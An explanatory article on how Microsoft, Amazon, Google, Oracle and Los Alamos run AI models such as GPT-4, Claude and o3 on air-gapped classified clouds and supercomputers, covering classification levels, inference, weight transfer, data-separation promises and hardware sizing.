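# Air-gapped classified clouds and supercomputers that run advanced AI models

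## What an air-gapped classified system is and which ones run AI models

An air-gapped classified AI system is a set of computers that holds secret government information, has no connection to the internet and runs an artificial intelligence model on its own hardware. The United States has had such systems since May 2024, when Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's language model GPT-4 into a cloud for Top Secret work. Amazon followed with models from the AI company Anthropic. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI models on a supercomputer called Venado. People who use these systems want help with much the same tasks as other office workers, such as writing summaries, first drafts and computer code, but they are not allowed to paste a Secret report into a public chatbot.

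A commercial AI service gets its updates, monitoring and much of its technical help over the internet, but an isolated one has to get them another way. An isolated system's outside support is everything it still needs from beyond its boundary, including electricity, spare parts, staff with security clearances and new models.

### What an air gap separates

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines an air gap between two systems as one where they are not physically connected and data crosses only by hand, under human control. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to an industry mailing list on network security, discussed a proposal to rule out wireless links as well, and expected anything called "air gapped" to have a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation.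 Engineers often call the protected side of the gap the high side and the connected side the low side (TechTarget).

Every isolated system that runs an AI model has had at least one transfer across its gap, because somebody had to bring the model in. Google's public manual for its isolated product, *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, describes the basic procedure. Staff download the software on a connected machine, copy it to a portable drive, carry the drive to the isolated site and compute a checksum there, which is a short number derived from a file's contents. If the file has changed on the way, its checksum will almost certainly not match the one Google published. An update bundle is a package of software, model files and checksums that staff prepare for such a trip.

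A classified cloud is air-gapped from the internet but connected to the classified network it serves. Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, and a classified cloud region is one that a company runs for classified work and keeps apart from its public cloud. A classified network is a closed government network that often spans many sites and thousands of users, such as SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. Microsoft's cloud for Secret information has three regions more than 500 miles apart and a direct connection to SIPRNet, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

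The customers of such a cloud also share machines. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security rules for military use of commercial clouds, requires physical separation only from customers outside the federal government. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) allows federal customers to be separated from one another by software alone. An air gap is therefore a strong defense against a stranger on the internet but a much weaker one against a cleared employee or an intruder already on the closed network.

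### Secret, Top Secret and the Impact Levels

The United States sorts classified information into three main levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The level depends on the harm a leak would do to national security, which is "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Some programs further restrict who may know about them, and the Defense Department calls these Special Access Programs.

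The Defense Department (the present administration calls it the Department of War) uses a separate scale, called Impact Levels, for cloud services. DISA's guide lists four levels. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified information of rising sensitivity, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to Secret. Customers reach a Level 2 service over the internet, but IL6 requires private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits. An IL6 provider must also dedicate the entire infrastructure to government work, but DISA expects that infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of what the company sells to everyone else.

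Impact Level 7 (IL7) is a looser term, used in practice for environments above Secret. DISA's guide covers systems only up to Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. The *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History* records that a section on clouds above Level 6 in an older edition was removed "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". The department uses the label anyway, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Microsoft's and Amazon's Top Secret clouds operate under the intelligence agencies' own rules, Intelligence Community Directive 503.

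Under either rulebook, a system needs an authorization, the government's formal decision that the system may handle information of a given classification. A company can install a model before that authorization is granted. Microsoft's GPT-4 was live in May 2024, but Pentagon officials could use it only after accreditation, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

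### Why a model can answer without the internet

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers stored in files. Training sets these numbers. Software has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual piece, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The AI companies train their models on their own large computers before the models reach a classified site. The trained weights are ordinary files that anyone with access can copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

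Running the finished model is called inference. Suppose an analyst on a Top Secret network asks for a summary of a forty-page report. The analyst's computer sends the request and the report over the closed network to a data center in the classified region. Software there checks that the analyst has permission and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Processors that already hold the weights in memory then carry out a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and the result is a probability for every token that might come next:

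p(next token) = f(weights, all tokens so far)

The software picks a token from the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. It then sends the summary back over the same closed network. The calculation needs only the weights, the software, the processors and the analyst's text, which are all inside that network. People who use ChatGPT at home need the internet because OpenAI's weights are stored somewhere else.

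An isolated model can't access the live web, and it has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents on the classified network and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized set of data.

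A static model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. William Chappell, then Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told a Bloomberg reporter that the Top Secret GPT-4 was static and could read files without learning from them. His reason was that a model that learned from its users' questions might later reveal what was in them (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). Ordinary inference leaves a model's weights unchanged on connected machines too, so the air gap is not what makes the model static. The air gap does make it harder for a company to collect its customers' conversations and train its next model on them.

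### The known installations

Microsoft has the longest public record. Manson reported that the company spent 18 months on its Top Secret system, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory access the model. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), the government authorized the company to offer OpenAI models at IL6 in February 2025 and at Top Secret by April. DefenseScoop later reported that the models included GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

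Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, opened its first Secret region in 2017. Its Top Secret cloud spans two regions, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). AWS added language models in January 2025, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025). Bedrock is the service through which AWS customers use AI models. That November, AWS added Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's own Nova Lite to the eastern Secret region, according to its *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). In 2026, Amazon added a Secret cloud for defense contractors, with the arms maker Northrop Grumman as its first user, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

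Google instead ships racks of equipment to the customer's own building. Its Distributed Cloud received authorization for Top Secret work in 2024, and Palmer (2025), a Google executive, announced its IL6 authorization in May 2025. It is less clear whether anyone runs Google's Gemini models on it for classified work. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* describes Gemini on this cloud as cleared for Secret and Top Secret workloads. But Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* relays a report that Google was still negotiating with the Defense Department over using Gemini in classified settings and over the additional processors to run it. The Pentagon therefore seems not to have deployed Gemini for classified work at that point.

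Oracle claims ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with services at IL6, at Top Secret and for Special Access Programs, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). Oracle did not name any model that runs in the classified regions.

| Operator and system | Classification | Hardware made public | Models named | Year |
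|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | Overhauled supercomputer in Iowa as part of the project; chips undisclosed | GPT-4, later GPT-4o | Live 2024, authorized 2025 |
| Microsoft, Azure Government Secret | Secret (IL6) | Three regions; chips undisclosed | OpenAI models, versions unnamed | Authorized 2025 |
| Amazon, Top Secret cloud | Top Secret | Two regions; chips undisclosed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Titan Text Embeddings v2 | 2025 |
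| Amazon, Secret-East region | Secret (IL6) | Undisclosed | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Nova Lite, Titan Text Embeddings v2 | 2025 |
| Amazon, Secret Cloud for Industry | Secret (IL6) | Undisclosed | None named | 2026 |
| Google, Distributed Cloud | Secret (IL6) and Top Secret | Racks on the customer's site | Gemini on offer; classified use unconfirmed | Authorized 2024 and 2025 |
| Oracle, government regions | Secret (IL6), Top Secret, Special Access Programs | Undisclosed | None named | Company claim, 2026 |
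| Los Alamos National Laboratory, Venado | Classified nuclear weapons work | Nvidia Grace Hopper chips | OpenAI reasoning models | 2025 |

The table does not yet include several larger promises. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the government. Washington Technology reports that this sum covers the Secret and Top Secret regions as well as GovCloud, which is unclassified, so the isolated share is unknown. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to sell its models through Amazon for classified work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026). In May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies for IL6 and IL7 but did not say when any model would be available.

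Allied governments have mostly announced contracts for systems that do not exist yet. Australia said in July 2024 that Amazon would build it a Top Secret cloud for A$2 billion over a decade. Britain's Ministry of Defence and NATO's communications agency signed up for Google's air-gapped cloud in the second half of 2025. There is less public information about China. Reporters have found procurement notices in which China's military requests models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but these do not prove that an isolated system is running.

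### What the evidence is worth

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that sell them. Their announcements are fairly reliable on names and dates, which customers and competitors can check, but give almost no information about how many processors a site has, how many people use it or what breaks. Chappell's statement that GPT-4 was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet is a vendor's claim that outsiders cannot confirm, because they cannot survey secret systems.

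The War Department's release on the eight agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reports more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Breaking Defense notes that this platform is unclassified, so the figure doesn't measure use on classified networks.

Court papers are a newer source. The administration's attempt to ban Anthropic from government work led to lawsuits, in which each party has to give its version of events and can contest the other's. Reporters have also observed first-hand on a few press visits, within the limits their hosts set.

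Public manuals for similar commercial products fill some of the remaining gaps. They are somewhat reliable because DISA expects an IL6 cloud to closely copy the commercial one. But they can mislead readers about which features are available, because the classified copy may lack some of them. When AWS opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud, it left Knowledge Bases, the built-in retrieval tool, and Agents, which handles multi-step tasks, for future releases.

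## How Microsoft and Amazon brought AI models into classified clouds

Microsoft had run a Top Secret cloud for almost three years before it put a language model there. It opened that cloud to customers in August 2021, with authorization under Directive 503 and buildings that met the intelligence agencies' standard for secure facilities, according to ExecutiveBiz. The engineers who later brought in GPT-4 already had secure data centers on a closed network, but they needed a way to run a large language model without the connected services that normally support it.

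### Microsoft's eighteen months

The work began in 2022. William Chappell, who led it, told Manson that it was a passion project and that his team wasn't sure at first how to do it. Counting back eighteen months from the launch puts the start around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. The early work may therefore have focused more on the computers and software around the model than on the model itself, although Microsoft, as a major investor in OpenAI, could have known about GPT-4 before its release.

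While that work was under way, Microsoft found a simpler solution for unclassified agencies. In June 2023 it began offering GPT-4 and the older GPT-3 to users of Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Offers OpenAI's GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers*, 2023). Officials' questions travelled from the government cloud over Microsoft's private network to the computers that held the model. Microsoft promised that government data would never leave that network for the public internet, TechRadar reported. Top Secret questions may not leave their classified network, even over a private connection, so Microsoft had to install the model inside that network.

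Microsoft overhauled its AI supercomputer in Iowa for the project, presumably because a model of GPT-4's size needs many specialized processors working together, and ordinary cloud data centers consist mostly of general-purpose servers. It is unclear whether the Top Secret service runs on the Iowa machine or whether Microsoft used the machine only to prepare and test the system. The Stack took the machine to be the service's own infrastructure. If the service does run there, Microsoft must have disconnected the machine from any internet-connected network it had served before.

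The service went live on Thursday, 2 May 2024. Chappell announced it the following Tuesday at an AI exhibition in Washington. He said it was already answering questions and ran on "a special network that's only accessible by the US government". The intelligence agencies had not yet accredited it for its roughly 10,000 potential users, and DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* later described the May installation as a test. Approval for wider use came in January 2025. The account of the launch comes only from Microsoft, because neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded to Manson's request for comment.

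American intelligence officials had wanted something like this for a while. The CIA had introduced a chatbot for unclassified work in 2023, and Sheetal Patel, an assistant director at the agency, told a conference in April 2024 that countries were racing to use generative AI on intelligence data. The chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was less enthusiastic. Writing as "Adam C", he had said in 2023 that language models showed promise as assistants for repetitive tasks, but according to The Stack, he called them "a really sketchy technology" for analysts in the same month as Patel's speech.

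### What has to come in besides the weights

A commercial AI service depends on many smaller services, which usually run elsewhere in the same company's cloud. An isolated region needs its own copy of each one. Serving software loads the weights onto the processors, queues incoming requests and returns the answers. An identity service checks who is asking and which documents that person may open. Content filters screen questions and answers. Security officers need logs of who asked what, in case they must investigate a leak. Retrieval needs a document search system. Programmers need tools and an application programming interface (API), a documented way for their software to send requests to the model.

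At the launch, Microsoft confirmed these parts only in general terms. Chappell told Manson that the company had moved GPT-4 and "key elements that support it" into the cloud. He told DefenseScoop that the capability Microsoft had on the unclassified side now existed at Top Secret too, and that customers could fine-tune the model, add their own data and build their own workflows. Fine-tuning requires training software as well as inference software, so his remark implies that Microsoft had brought in both, though he was promoting a product. This is consistent with his description of the model as static, since customers fine-tune it deliberately and separately from ordinary use.

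In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), Microsoft announced that the government had authorized 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud, including identity and database products, the Azure OpenAI service and Azure Machine Learning, which lets customers run open-source models or build their own. In April 2025, Microsoft stated that its document search and content safety services were available in both classified clouds. These dates show when customers could officially use a product, not when Microsoft installed it. Its engineers may have installed the document search service with GPT-4 in 2024 or added it months later.

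| Part | Evidence for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Status at the May 2024 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Chappell said that the model was answering questions | Inferred with near certainty; product unnamed |
| Identity and access control | Authorized identity products, January 2025 (Microsoft) | Inferred |
| Content filters | Content safety service available by April 2025 (Microsoft) | Inferred |
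| Logging | No specific public statement about the launch | Inferred from normal practice |
| Document search | Azure AI Search available by April 2025 (Microsoft) | Uncertain; Chappell said only that customers could add their data |
| Developer tools | Fine-tuning and custom workflows (DefenseScoop); Azure Machine Learning authorized January 2025 | Confirmed in general terms |

Microsoft's public documentation does not resolve the uncertain rows. The company publishes a list of authorized services for each Impact Level up to IL6, but for Top Secret it refers readers to Microsoft account representatives. On its current page for government customers, Microsoft says that Entra ID, its identity service, controls access for both classified and unclassified work, and warns that not every product is available in every cloud.

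### Amazon's regions before Bedrock

Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, seven years before Microsoft's Top Secret cloud became generally available. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* calls Amazon's region the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported much the same claim from Teresa Carlson, then head of AWS's government business. The intelligence agencies used the region under a $600 million contract, according to Silicon UK's *AWS ‘Secret Region’ Serves US Government Customers* (2017).

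The Secret region followed in 2017. Intelligence agencies could use it under their existing contract. AWS said at the time that other departments needed their own contracts and access to a Secret-level network. Amazon added a second Top Secret region in 2021 and a second Secret region in October 2025.

AWS adds services to these regions one at a time. AWS (2024) announced in December that AWS Organizations was available in the Secret region, seven years after the region opened. Large customers use this fairly basic administrative tool to manage many accounts and pay their bills together. AWS says it also opened a marketplace in the Secret region with 170 products from 30 outside software vendors. So by the time Amazon wanted to add language models, its staff had been moving its own and other companies' software into isolated regions for years. Microsoft also had an isolated cloud in use before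 it added a model, but Amazon has not published an account like Chappell's, and how long Amazon prepared is unknown.

Claude first reached a classified cloud on Amazon's infrastructure through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. In early November 2024 Claude became available as part of Palantir's AI platform in the company's accredited IL6 environment, which AWS supported, according to TechPowerUp (2024). The companies ran it with Amazon SageMaker, an already accredited general service for building and running machine-learning models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that the companies expected customers to use Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and prepare for urgent operations.

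### What Bedrock does

Two months later, on 13 January 2025, AWS announced Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud, and agencies could get Claude directly from Amazon. AWS runs the models on Bedrock, and an agency's program sends text to a single API, specifies a model and gets the result back. The agency doesn't have to reserve processors or install serving software, and its programmers can switch to a newer model with small changes to their code.

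At its launch, AWS described the supporting features in more detail than Microsoft had. Bedrock came with a web console, "playgrounds" for trying out prompts, and Guardrails, content filters that the customer configures. Customers could also keep requests on private connections inside the cloud and encrypt their data with their own keys.

Titan Text Embeddings v2, one of the two models at launch, turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers instead of writing answers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can compare the lists to find reports relevant to an analyst's question, even when the question and the reports share few words. AWS had postponed its ready-made retrieval tool, but customers with some programming skill could build their own from Titan and Claude.

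The choice of models is much narrower in classified clouds. Bedrock started in the Secret-East region with three models, while AWS has since listed models from six families for the unclassified GovCloud, including OpenAI's models, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok.

### Keeping prompts from the model's developer

An agency that uses Claude on Bedrock depends on both AWS and Anthropic, and AWS promises that the agency's text never reaches Anthropic. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in each region where Bedrock is available, and that only Bedrock's staff operate it. After the developer delivers its model, AWS makes a complete copy of the developer's inference and training software in that account. Anthropic's employees have no access to the account, so they can't read the prompts, answers or logs.

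AWS also promised its Top Secret customers that Bedrock would not retain their content or use it to improve the underlying models. Microsoft similarly promises that prompts in its Top Secret cloud are not available to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot inspect these arrangements in a classified region, but the air gap makes the promises more believable because a developer's employees can't reach the machines over the internet.

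In June 2026 AWS changed the terms for some models in its public cloud. Customers who want to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 must let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days, for safety purposes, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Securosis, a firm of security analysts, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because it kept model developers away from their data. It quoted AWS's warning that shared data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", but noted that Anthropic's support article says the retained data stays in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thought both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where it is stored. AWS still promises on its general Bedrock security page that the service "never shares your data with model providers" (AWS).

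AWS's documentation of the new rule does not mention classified regions. The rule could hardly apply there as written, since AWS may not send Secret prompts to uncleared reviewers at Anthropic. AWS does grant exemptions to individual accounts, in coordination with the developer. To offer such a model on a classified network, the companies would probably need either an exemption or cleared reviewers working inside the region.

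### What a second region adds

An AWS region contains several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. Customers can copy data between zones synchronously, meaning the system confirms a change only after both copies exist. They copy data between regions asynchronously, so the distant copy is updated slightly later and a sudden failure can destroy the most recent changes. However, the distant copy survives if the whole original region is lost.

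Leo Garciga, the US Army's chief information officer, said that the Army would use the second Secret region as a backup site for combat applications. The western location also shortens delays for users in that half of the country, according to AWS (2025). ITPro's *AWS launches its second Top Secret region* reported that the earlier expansion at Top Secret also let customers keep their systems available by spreading them across two regions.

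To take over an AI service, though, a second region needs the model, the serving software and enough free processors, as well as a copy of the data. AWS's November 2025 announcement of Bedrock covered only Secret-East, although Secret-West had opened a month earlier. If Secret-East had failed that week, an Army unit might still have had its documents in Secret-West but not Claude on Bedrock to summarize them. AWS said only that the January 2025 launch was in "the AWS Top Secret cloud", so it is unclear whether Bedrock runs in one or both of that cloud's regions.

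### Who was first

Chappell said in May 2024 that no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that his company was "the first frontier AI company" to deploy its models in the government's classified networks. A frontier company is one that develops the most capable models of its time. GPT-4 had been on a Top Secret network for six months when Claude appeared in Palantir's environment, so both statements can be true only if Amodei meant something narrower than Chappell did.

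He may have meant approved use. In November 2024 GPT-4 was still waiting for accreditation in the Top Secret cloud, whereas Palantir's environment already had its IL6 authorization. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* supports this interpretation, describing Anthropic as the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's classified hurdles, in late 2024. By that measure Claude was about two months ahead of OpenAI's models, although Claude was cleared for Secret information and OpenAI's models for Top Secret.

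Another, weaker defense of Amodei's claim is that his sentence is about companies that deploy their own models, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, installed GPT-4. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir and AWS as a member, but like OpenAI, it depended on other companies' classified systems. Palantir operated the platform and AWS the cloud that hosted Claude, and Fortune (2026) credits their infrastructure with making Anthropic's access possible.

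Some journalists have claimed more than Anthropic has. Another article in Scientific American calls Claude, "by public accounts", the first large language model inside classified systems. Microsoft's launch contradicts that, unless one excludes models still in testing.

Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, announced on 10 May 2023 that it was deploying the first large language model on a classified network, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. The announcement came almost a year before GPT-4 went live at Top Secret. Scale also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to make a second product, Defense Llama. On 4 November, three days before Anthropic and its partners announced their arrangement, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials were already using Defense Llama in several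 classified environments.

The words "major" in Chappell's claim and "frontier" in Amodei's could both exclude Scale, which had adapted Meta's model for Defense Llama instead of training one from scratch. Scale's 2023 announcement also doesn't specify when soldiers could use the system. If it was working by that summer, Microsoft's GPT-4 was at most the first model of its size and ability to run on a classified network.

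## Carrying model weights into a nuclear weapons laboratory

OpenAI delivered the weights of one of its leading models to Los Alamos, a government-owned laboratory that runs them on its own supercomputer. Los Alamos is one of three laboratories that look after the American nuclear arsenal for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, installed AI models in data centers that they operate themselves. Outsiders know more about the Los Alamos delivery than about any of the cloud companies' transfers because a reporter later visited the site.

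### From the agreement to classified use

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network. The o-series models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and usually do better at mathematics and science than models that answer at once. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model", which left room for a newer one by the time of delivery.

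OpenAI planned to do the work with Microsoft. Microsoft's exact role is unclear, but its engineers knew from the GPT-4 project what an OpenAI model needs to run without a connection to OpenAI's computers.

The laboratory's staff also knew OpenAI's products. They had worked with the company to assess o1's reasoning, and one division was studying how scientists could safely use GPT-4o in bioscience, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Engadget also reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review proposed uses and advise on safety. OpenAI therefore expected to stay involved after the delivery through a few cleared employees.

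According to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, a reasoning model that the company had released to the public the month before. Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, did not see the delivery and gives no source for it, but he interviewed several of the laboratory's computing managers, who would have known about it.

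It is unclear when Venado changed networks. According to Vox, scientists first used the new system for a wide range of research, and the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network in August 2025 so they could use it for weapons work. But on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". That phrase suggests a move before August, since most people would describe a move three weeks earlier as "this month", though it could cover one in early August. NNSA (2025) used the same phrase in its version of the announcement, which mentions the o-series without naming o3.

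If Vox has the order right, o3 ran for up to three months on a machine that could not yet hold nuclear secrets. If the move came before May, OpenAI's staff carried the weights directly into a classified system. The laboratory may also have moved the machine in stages and received final approval in August, which would make both accounts roughly correct. In each case, o3 was in classified use by 28 August, seven months after the agreement.

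The armed guards were probably there to protect OpenAI's property. When o3 arrived, it had never been exposed to the laboratory's secrets, and anyone could pay to use it over the internet. But the weights were not public, and OpenAI had strong reasons to keep them private.

### Venado and the people who use it

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado with the chip company Nvidia, and it went into service in 2024. Vox counts about 3,480 Nvidia "superchips" in the machine, but only about three quarters are of much use for a large language model. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement of August 2025, 2,560 are Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The other 920 are Grace CPU superchips, each with 144 ordinary processor cores and no GPU.

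Vox also gives Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second. The figure fits the GPUs alone. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), a newsletter about a future machine, lists a top speed of 4 petaflops for a Hopper GPU in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse and fast kind that works for AI:

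2,560 GPUs × 4 petaflops = 10,240 petaflops ≈ 10 exaflops

Most physics simulations need more exact arithmetic, which Venado performs much more slowly. This helps explain why it ranked only 19th in the world in August 2025 despite its high headline speed.

Researchers at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia in Albuquerque and Lawrence Livermore near San Francisco) share the system. The number who use o3 is unknown. Engadget reported that about 15,000 scientists would get access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI gave that figure as the number of scientists at the national laboratories, many of whom may have no clearance or reason to use a classified machine.

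Users type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with the public ChatGPT. Officials would not let Keating try it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told him that demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Grider is well placed to know, but he also runs the machine, and he gave no figures for users or requests. His remark is also not evidence that the answers were good.

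Venado does two jobs for the weapons program. It runs simulations, in which programs written by physicists calculate how a weapon's materials behave under stress. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so its scientists now rely on these calculations and the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Grider's description of giving a simulated weapon a "disease" and blowing it up a thousand different ways refers to this work. Venado also runs o3, which can help a scientist write code, interpret results or plan an experiment but does not replace the simulation programs. In the August announcement, NNSA's acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, listed analyzing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities as uses of AI. The laboratory named research on aging plutonium and on safeguards against biological threats.

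Even on the classified network, o3 can't access all of the laboratory's data. Grider showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. A scientist who wanted o3 to work with those records would first need someone to copy them to a system that Venado can reach.

Livermore has its own supercomputer for classified weapons simulations, El Capitan, which is faster than Venado. The January and August 2025 announcements name only Venado as a host for OpenAI's models, and they list Livermore's scientists among Venado's users.

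### How long it takes to copy and load a large model

OpenAI has not published the size of o3. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, which is about the size of some models that anyone can download, gives an idea of the task. Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. If each takes up one byte, the size of the file is:

1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 trillion bytes = 1.05 terabytes

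A good portable drive can hold the 1,050-gigabyte file and transfer about 1 gigabyte per second, so each copy takes about 17.5 minutes. Staff must copy the file at least twice, once onto the drive and once off it, and read it again to compute the checksum. The whole process takes about an hour.

The file then has to go from storage into GPU memory. Each Hopper chip in Venado has 96 gigabytes, according to the newsletter, so the 1,050 gigabytes of weights alone need at least 11 chips. Eleven chips would leave only 6 gigabytes free, which is far too little in practice because the software must also keep intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Sixteen chips would leave 486 gigabytes free.

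| Bytes per parameter | File size | Time to copy once at 1 GB per second | Hopper GPUs for the weights alone (96 GB each) | Rubin GPUs for the weights alone (280 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 TB | 35 minutes | 22 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.05 TB | 17.5 minutes | 11 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 TB | about 9 minutes | 6 | 2 |

Los Alamos has ordered Nvidia's Rubin chips for its next machines. Developers can store the same model at different precisions. Using fewer bytes per parameter makes the model smaller and faster, but using too few makes its answers worse.

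On these assumptions, 16 copies of the model, at 16 GPUs each, would occupy 256 of Venado's 2,560 GPUs and leave 90% of them for simulations. It is not known how the laboratory actually divides the machine.

Memory speed is a tighter limit than memory capacity. To produce one token, each GPU must read its share of the weights from memory. At 4 terabytes per second, the lower of the newsletter's figures for Hopper, a chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read 96 gigabytes. A copy of the model spread over 11 chips can therefore give one user at most about 40 tokens per second. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens of intermediate steps would keep that user waiting for about two minutes. Real systems can be faster because many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and more chips can share the reading. Each reading can also serve many users at once.

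Copying takes about an hour, so it explains little of the three months between the delivery in May and the announcement in August. The laboratory's staff also had to set up the serving software, connect users at three sites and get approval for classified work. A single pocket-sized drive could hold a model of this size, so OpenAI's staff may have used the extra briefcases for spare copies, for software or to carry encrypted files and their keys separately.

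### The research that lost its machine

When Venado moved to the classified network, researchers without clearances lost access to it. Vox reported that the move cut off several ongoing scientific projects. The laboratory wrote in August 2025 that "the plan was always to move the machine to a secure network".

Scientists had meanwhile used Venado for many kinds of research. At its launch, Galen Shipman, now the laboratory's chief architect of advanced systems, talked about detailed ocean simulations, which take enormous computing power and which governments need to adapt to climate change (Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024)). A team led by a researcher named Perez used its GPUs to simulate materials atom by atom and hoped to train a single model that could describe any material, even in extreme conditions, according to Los Alamos National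 Laboratory. Another group wanted to design fracture-resistant materials and automate parts of that work with AI agents, according to a companion article from the laboratory. The laboratory also credited the machine with advances in research on DNA and the power grid. It is not clear which of these projects were still running at the time of the move, or which got time on another computer.

A cloud company can add a classified region while its public ones keep running, but Los Alamos had only one Venado, so moving it to a classified network took it away from researchers on unclassified projects. A laboratory can in principle move a machine back to an open network, but its staff would first have to clear or destroy every part that might have held secrets, so those researchers had to wait for new hardware.

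### Mission, Vision and the question of a successor

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in October 2025 that HPE and Nvidia will build two supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission will do only classified work and will replace Crossroads, an older machine for weapons simulations. Vision will have similar AI capabilities but will be available for unclassified research, including energy and medicine, so it will make up for the loss of Venado.

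Vox expected Mission and Vision to debut in the summer of 2026, but only a first server with Nvidia's new Vera processor was due then, for testing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) and NNSA (2026) both put full deployment in 2027 and 2028. In August 2025 the laboratory still planned a new AI machine for basic research in 2026. If that was Vision, it is at least a year late, and the researchers who lost Venado in 2025 will have had no direct replacement for about two years or more.

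Mission will have three parts, and the June 2026 newsletter gives a delivery date for each.

| Part of Mission | Main purpose | Delivery planned |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight | Running the largest AI models | November 2026 |
| Sandstone | Training AI models, including ones with more than 500 billion parameters; medium-sized simulations | September 2027 |
| Ranger | The most complex weapons simulations | September 2027 |

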